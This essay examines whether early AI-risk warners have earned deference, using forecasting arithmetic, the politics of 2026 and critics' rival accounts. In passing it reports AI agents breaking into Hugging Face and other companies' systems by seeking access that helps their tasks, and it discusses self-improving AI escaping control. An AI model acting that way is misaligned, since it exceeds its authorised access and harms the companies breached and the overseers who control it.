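People who say that the early warners have earned a hearing often mean that the warners' judgement should now carry more weight than other people's. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The early warners predicted powerful and dangerous AI long before most people did.
2. Their prediction was specific, and most informed people thought it unlikely.
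3. The reasoning behind that prediction also leads to their present warnings, including the one about extinction.
4. Their record as a whole is good.
5. So other people should defer to them, which means adopting their judgement without checking the argument for it.

Matthews relied on something like this when he wrote that he now trusts the whole community more. The fifth step can fail even if the first four are true.

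### Being early

A forecast is worth more than an explanation given afterwards, because the forecaster couldn't have adjusted it to fit the facts. People in AI safety therefore treat an early start as a credential. When the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit arm, chose co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead its work on "AI resilience", the researcher David Krueger objected that Zaremba had called him crazy at a 2016 conference for worrying about existential risk "before it was cool". According to Mowshowitz in *AI #161 Part 2*, Zaremba now says people have to take such risks seriously.

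If Krueger remembers this correctly, it is a fair reason to doubt that Zaremba would spot the next danger early, but a much weaker reason to think that someone who was worried in 2016 would spend the foundation's money better.

If being first conferred authority, most of it would belong to Wiener and I. J. Good, who are both dead. Defenders of the living warners can reply that persistence also counts. A commenter on Garfinkel's post about Yudkowsky's failed forecasts argued that Yudkowsky had led people to take AI risk seriously when almost nobody was discussing it, and that leading academics had since become interested. Garfinkel agreed and thought he should perhaps have emphasized this more. Drawing that attention was a real achievement, but a persistent and persuasive writer can also convince people of a false view.

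### A specific and unlikely prediction

A correct forecast earns more credit the less likely other people thought it was. For example, Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who spoke to the Washington Post in September 2026, hadn't taken Dario Amodei seriously when Amodei made the fairly specific prediction that AI would take over software engineering. According to the version in La Nación, Lambert no longer writes code, because AI does it for him.

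Many of the predictions now credited to the early warners are vague. "AI will be dangerous" could come true in many ways, and Danielle Citron had documented one of them by 2008. Omohundro's argument about harmless goals holds up better, because he identified a specific kind of misbehaviour many years before OpenAI's agents did something similar.

Defenders also point out that many experts have moved towards the warners' view. The commenter on Garfinkel's post compared Yudkowsky to the first person to say that people should take nuclear war seriously, five years before anyone started building the bombs. Garfinkel replied with a hypothetical forecaster who, in 2020, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50 per cent. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, though these stayed much closer to zero than to 50 per cent. Garfinkel didn't think this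 would show that the forecaster had been better calibrated.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 50 per cent likely happen about half the time. Other people's opinions play no part in that test. Some invented numbers make the point clearer:

- The others start at 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose the invasion was five times as likely in a world heading for nuclear war as in a world that wasn't. Their odds rise to 5 to 49, or about 9 per cent.
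- The warner hears about the invasion too. The same reasoning takes the warner from even odds to odds of 5 to 1, or about 83 per cent.

The others raised their estimates towards the warner's old figure because of the invasion, but the warner should have raised theirs too. Measured in odds, they still disagree by a factor of 49. The others can still think that 50 per cent was far too high in 2020.

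No full-scale nuclear war had happened by the end of 2025. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. The warner's 2020 forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25, and the others' forecast of 2 per cent scores 0.0004. One outcome can't settle who had the better judgement, since an event with a 50 per cent chance fails to happen half the time. But it counts modestly against the warner, because the others thought peace about twice as likely as the warner did.

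When other people move towards the warner's view, that can still be evidence in the warner's favour. If the warner had also said that an invasion was likely when others doubted it, the invasion would earn the warner credit. And if people raise their estimates after almost every piece of news, they probably started too low, because a careful forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. The AI Impacts surveys show little sign of such a pattern so far, since the median estimate of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016 and rose only in the latest survey.

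### From technology to extinction

Lambert warned that people who showed foresight about technology may still be wrong in their more speculative predictions. He also thought that people who have been right for a decade and built hugely successful companies are more prone to a god complex.

His caution is justified, partly because the forecasts use different methods. Someone could predict better programming tools by watching each generation of models improve and expecting the next to improve too. Extinction isn't the next step in any such trend, so that forecast depends on an argument about what a superintelligence would want and whether people could stop it.

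The successful forecasts also often came from different people. Amodei foresaw AI programmers, while Yudkowsky spent years doubting neural networks, so Amodei's success is not a reason to trust Yudkowsky's 99 per cent estimate.

After the First World War, some writers predicted that the bombing of cities would destroy civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* credits them with foreseeing terror bombing but points out that they greatly overestimated its strategic effects. Someone who watched the bombers over London in 1940 could have wrongly concluded that, because these writers had foreseen the bombing, they were right about everything else.

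The best reply to Lambert is that the same argument applies to both the break-ins and the takeover. If an AI agent seeks access because access helps with its task, a more capable agent could seek more of it and be harder to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face therefore gives some support to the extinction argument's claims about motives, but much less to its claim that a machine could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

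The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes The Washington Post's editorial writers, who denied that those who work most closely with AI have "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become". (The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI company in 2025.) Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that staff at the big companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data on future models months ahead. That knowledge is useful, but it covers months rather than decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't work at those companies. The editorial writers' objection applies equally to anyone who promises that future machines will be safe.

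### Luck and the whole record

Suppose that 100 people without any special insight each make one bold forecast with a 5 per cent chance of coming true. About five of the forecasts will come true by luck, and if the forecasts are independent, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. If journalists then interview the people who were right and nobody looks up the rest, each person interviewed will seem to have had foresight.

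The example doesn't prove that the early warners were merely lucky. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 people have insight and their bold forecasts come true half the time, while the other 90 still succeed 5 per cent of the time. The table shows what an observer should conclude from a person's record alone.

| Record of bold forecasts | Expected number with insight | Expected number without | Chance that this person has insight |
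|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| One success | 5 | 4.5 | 53% |
| One success, then one failure | 2.5 | 4.3 | 37% |
| Two successes | 2.5 | 0.2 | 92% |

In this example, one success raises the observer's confidence a lot, but only to slightly above 50%. A mixed record is still better than no record, which supports Richard Ngo's defence of Yudkowsky. The second success matters so much because the example treats it as independent of the first. If two predictions both came true because neural networks improved, they are closer to one success than to two.

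Several things would help to tell skill from luck:

- The forecaster published all their forecasts in advance, with dates and probabilities, so that nobody can leave out the failures.
- They did well on several unrelated questions.
- Other people answered the same questions and did worse.
- The forecasts came true for the reasons the forecaster gave.

Yudkowsky's predictions have been weakest on how AI would arrive, as his debate with Robin Hanson shows. His expectation that a capable system would be hard to control has held up better.

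Some of his allies now make forecasts that others can score. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that in November 2026 Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI misalignment would make normal life impossible within a year at "maybe 20%". He was thinking of people being dead or enslaved, or suffering from related disasters such as a major war.

If life is normal in November 2027, someone who had given a 1 per cent chance that it wouldn't be will have done only slightly better than Shlegeris, because he gave a normal year an 80 per cent chance. It would take many forecasts like this to show which of them had better judgement.

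Sceptics' records count too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander argued that Pinker's repeated doubts about the next model were a reason to distrust his present doubts. This is a fair argument about capability, but anyone who accepts it should also count Yudkowsky's failed forecasts about nanotechnology against him.

### From a good record to deference

Even if the early warners' record were excellent, a reader could reasonably check their argument instead, since they have published it at length. But few people have the time or training to do that. Members of Congress vote on dozens of subjects they will never master, so they have to rely on other people's judgment.

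Garfinkel wanted people to take Yudkowsky's views into account without giving them much more weight than those of the next dozen people they might be inclined to trust, and to allow for signs that his estimates of risk run too high. This seems about right for the other early warners too.

It would also be hard to defer to the early warners as a group, because they disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regards shutting the technology down as unrealistic. Wennerberg describes its preferred plan as moving more slowly and building superintelligence around 2040, once people are confident about alignment. Amodei wants to pace frontier development while his company continues to build advanced AI. A senator who wanted to follow the warners' advice would still need another way to choose between them.

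A lawmaker has enough reason to spend an hour listening to someone with a record of good early forecasts. But banning a technology affects everyone, so that decision needs an argument that people outside the AI safety community have checked.

### What moved Congress

According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026), people had stopped talking about the end of the world and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties, but Soares had not moved on.

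Some members of Congress were already uneasy. At a House subcommittee round table in April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The Associated Press's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that many attendees were worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had made available only to selected customers. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire".

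Attention increased sharply after the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Soares's publisher told him he had sold more books in one day than he usually sold in a week. "The message never broke containment until now," he said, according to *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, got a text from his ex-girlfriend telling him this was exactly what he had been saying for years.

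Soares and his host kept a conference room door open during his crowded meeting in Washington, and members came in "frantically asking a bunch of questions", as Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes him. It seemed to him that they were asking such basic questions for the first time.

Lawmakers' choice of advisers also changed. In 2023 the Senate invited technology executives to its AI Insight Forums and asked them what rules they could accept. Bernie Sanders invited Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to a private briefing in September 2026, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

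The witnesses at a later Senate hearing on rogue AI included Daniel Kokotajlo and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. One spectator, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought most of the senators understood why self-improving AI might become harder to control. One senator asked whether to make such self-improvement illegal.

Having warned early seems to have been a minor reason for all this. Soares had been saying the same thing for years without getting such meetings. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, another Journal reprint, reports that Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, thought most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. He probably exaggerated, but the remark fits the timing. Lawmakers responded to a young man who had just left Anthropic, and to agents that had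 broken into a real company.

The early warners did have an explanation ready when frightened politicians wanted one. Greg Casar had already read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* when the news broke, and Sanders's guests had spent years on the subject.

They have had much less influence on the law. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. But the New York Times article *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (Sanger and Volz) found "almost no substantive response" from the government. When a reporter asked Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about human extinction, he said he had none and that his concern was losing the AI race.

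Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a list of the technology investigations lawmakers say they want. The newest entries, from late November and 1 December, concern Google's treatment of schools, Nvidia chips that reached China, and surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security.

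### A lineage through eugenics

Critics of the AI safety community offer rival accounts of where its warnings come from. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that much of the community's thinking descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They trace it through seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism (the hope of enhancing people through technology), Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, these movements adopted the early eugenicists' ideas about IQ and envision a superhuman intelligence that brings either paradise or apocalypse.

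Part of this lineage is well documented, including Yudkowsky's time among the Extropians. But a belief can have disreputable origins and still be true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists of every political persuasion still use. And Wiener worried about machines with badly chosen purposes decades before the Extropians existed.

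The story is stronger as a criticism of priorities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument and adds a count of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook research on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none made it their main subject. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers.

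The definitions explain some of this contrast. A language model sorted each paper into one category based on its title and abstract, and the instructions listed discrimination under ethics and loss of control under safety. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore normally count as ethics. But a paper can mention a subject without being mainly about it, so eight out of 2,182 is still very few.

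Silva also finds that most AI companies' safety frameworks don't require action when a model discriminates, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do. This matters because someone who defers to the early warners on the probability of extinction might also adopt their view of which harms deserve attention. Tegmark has argued that other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. That is true, but people suffering discrimination now need help whether or not extinction is likely.

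### Doom as publicity

In another rival story, the warnings are advertising. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the idea that AI could destroy humanity. He thinks the companies have encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are too advanced for anyone else to understand, and have come to believe it. Interviewers then assume that the people who build the technology know best.

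The best evidence for this story is financial. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a projected valuation of $2 trillion when Coxon and Hubinger posted their warnings. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* argues that talk of doom excites investors, and that AI executives often raise huge sums soon after issuing ominous warnings. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest instead that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found suspicion on the right too, with Republicans in Congress dismissing the warnings as a money grab.

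A company could have both motives, but a theory that explains boasting and slowing down equally well doesn't predict much. Mowshowitz also points out that AI companies discourage their current staff from discussing existential risk in public, which would make little sense if the warnings were advertising. Some employees have given up good jobs over the issue. Robert O'Callahan, who enjoyed his work on AI chips at Google, resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

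Ball is more convincing about expertise than about the origins of this fear. Companies with something to sell can amplify it, but it is older than they are. Ball is right that skill at building neural networks doesn't make anyone an expert on how governments and societies will respond to them.

Some critics find the publicity theory convincing because they think AI can't do very much. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* gives several examples, including the novelist Cory Doctorow, who called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". If he were right, executives who warned of extinction would almost have to be exaggerating or confused. But the view that AI can't do much is much harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into other companies' computers.

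Wennerberg, an outsider who accepts that AI safety researchers are sincere, thinks their manner makes them hard to believe. He argues that most people who expected a 10 to 50 per cent chance of extinction next year would be distraught, but these researchers calmly publish careful charts. He also suspects that some of them secretly enjoy the drama. Their manner may help explain why audiences laugh, but it isn't evidence of whether their warnings are right.

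### A coordinated campaign

In late October 2026 a student newspaper, the *Stanford Review*, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government slowdown of AI. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, builds the case from jobs, donations and dates:

- Two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require an off switch for AI systems. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced his own bill the same day. Both had received donations from Anthropic.
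- Five days later, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that called for a slowdown. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it.
- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the effective altruists' forum since 2015. He was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.

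The Washington Post found more evidence of this kind. La Nación reports that the fellowship where Hubinger gave his 2022 talk belongs to an educational non-profit that received more than $15 million in 2025 from AI safety's largest donor. Some AI safety organisations have also supported social-media influencers and lobbied members of Congress.

The community is organised and well funded, and it was ready to use the incident. But Wang's evidence mostly shows that people who share a cause know one another and work together. The link to Bankman-Fried's money is weaker than it looks. His exchange collapsed in 2022 and Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, so the money can't have come while Hedley was there. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, so effective altruists didn't need to invent it.

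Lieu's history doesn't fit the theory neatly. According to an earlier press report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI but later came to doubt that Congress needed to crack down on it. In his press release about the new bill, he cited the break-in as proof that the danger was no longer theoretical. Anthropic's donations might also have influenced him, but the break-in is enough to explain his renewed concern.

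Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry have also suggested that AI safety groups helped Coxon plan his exit. Coxon told the Journal that he had consulted others who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but had made the decision himself. He added that nobody could manufacture such a response.

The other side lobbies too. The same press report describes a "loosely coordinated campaign" against strict rules, led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that Altman was visiting congressional leaders of both parties in June 2026 to promote OpenAI's plan for federal oversight.

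Coordination does weaken one argument that the warners' supporters use. If a few organisers circulate a letter and 1,300 people sign it, the signatures are good evidence that many people inside the companies are worried. But they are not 1,300 independent judgements, because some signers will have been persuaded by the same few colleagues.

### One more failed apocalypse

Palladium describes AI as the latest in a long line of predicted disasters. After 1918, writers across the West expected industrial war to destroy civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear war, pollution, resource exhaustion, overpopulation and global warming. Civilisation has survived, and people seem to want more technological apocalypses than have happened.

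The pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of one's own fear. The article also points out that popular fears of this kind were not a feature of the early Industrial Revolution. In the nineteenth century, intellectuals worried about running out of coal, but the public hardly noticed. If fear of technology simply tracked the danger, its sudden spread after one terrible war would be odd.

But the article's list is weak evidence against any particular warning. Some of the dangers haven't passed, since thousands of nuclear weapons still exist. Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Fear of another war helped create the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of warships, though neither prevented the Second World War. And no list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to compile it.

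Five failures are also too few to show that a sixth prediction is almost certainly wrong. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a short record by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, then dividing the first by the second. With no successes in five attempts it gives one in seven, or about 14 per cent, which is higher than the 10 per cent that Hubinger gave as his minimum. That figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, because the formula uses no information about AI and starts from the generous assumption that every success rate is equally likely. The article concedes that people should judge each prediction of doom on its own reasoning, and the same applies to predictions from people who were right about something else.
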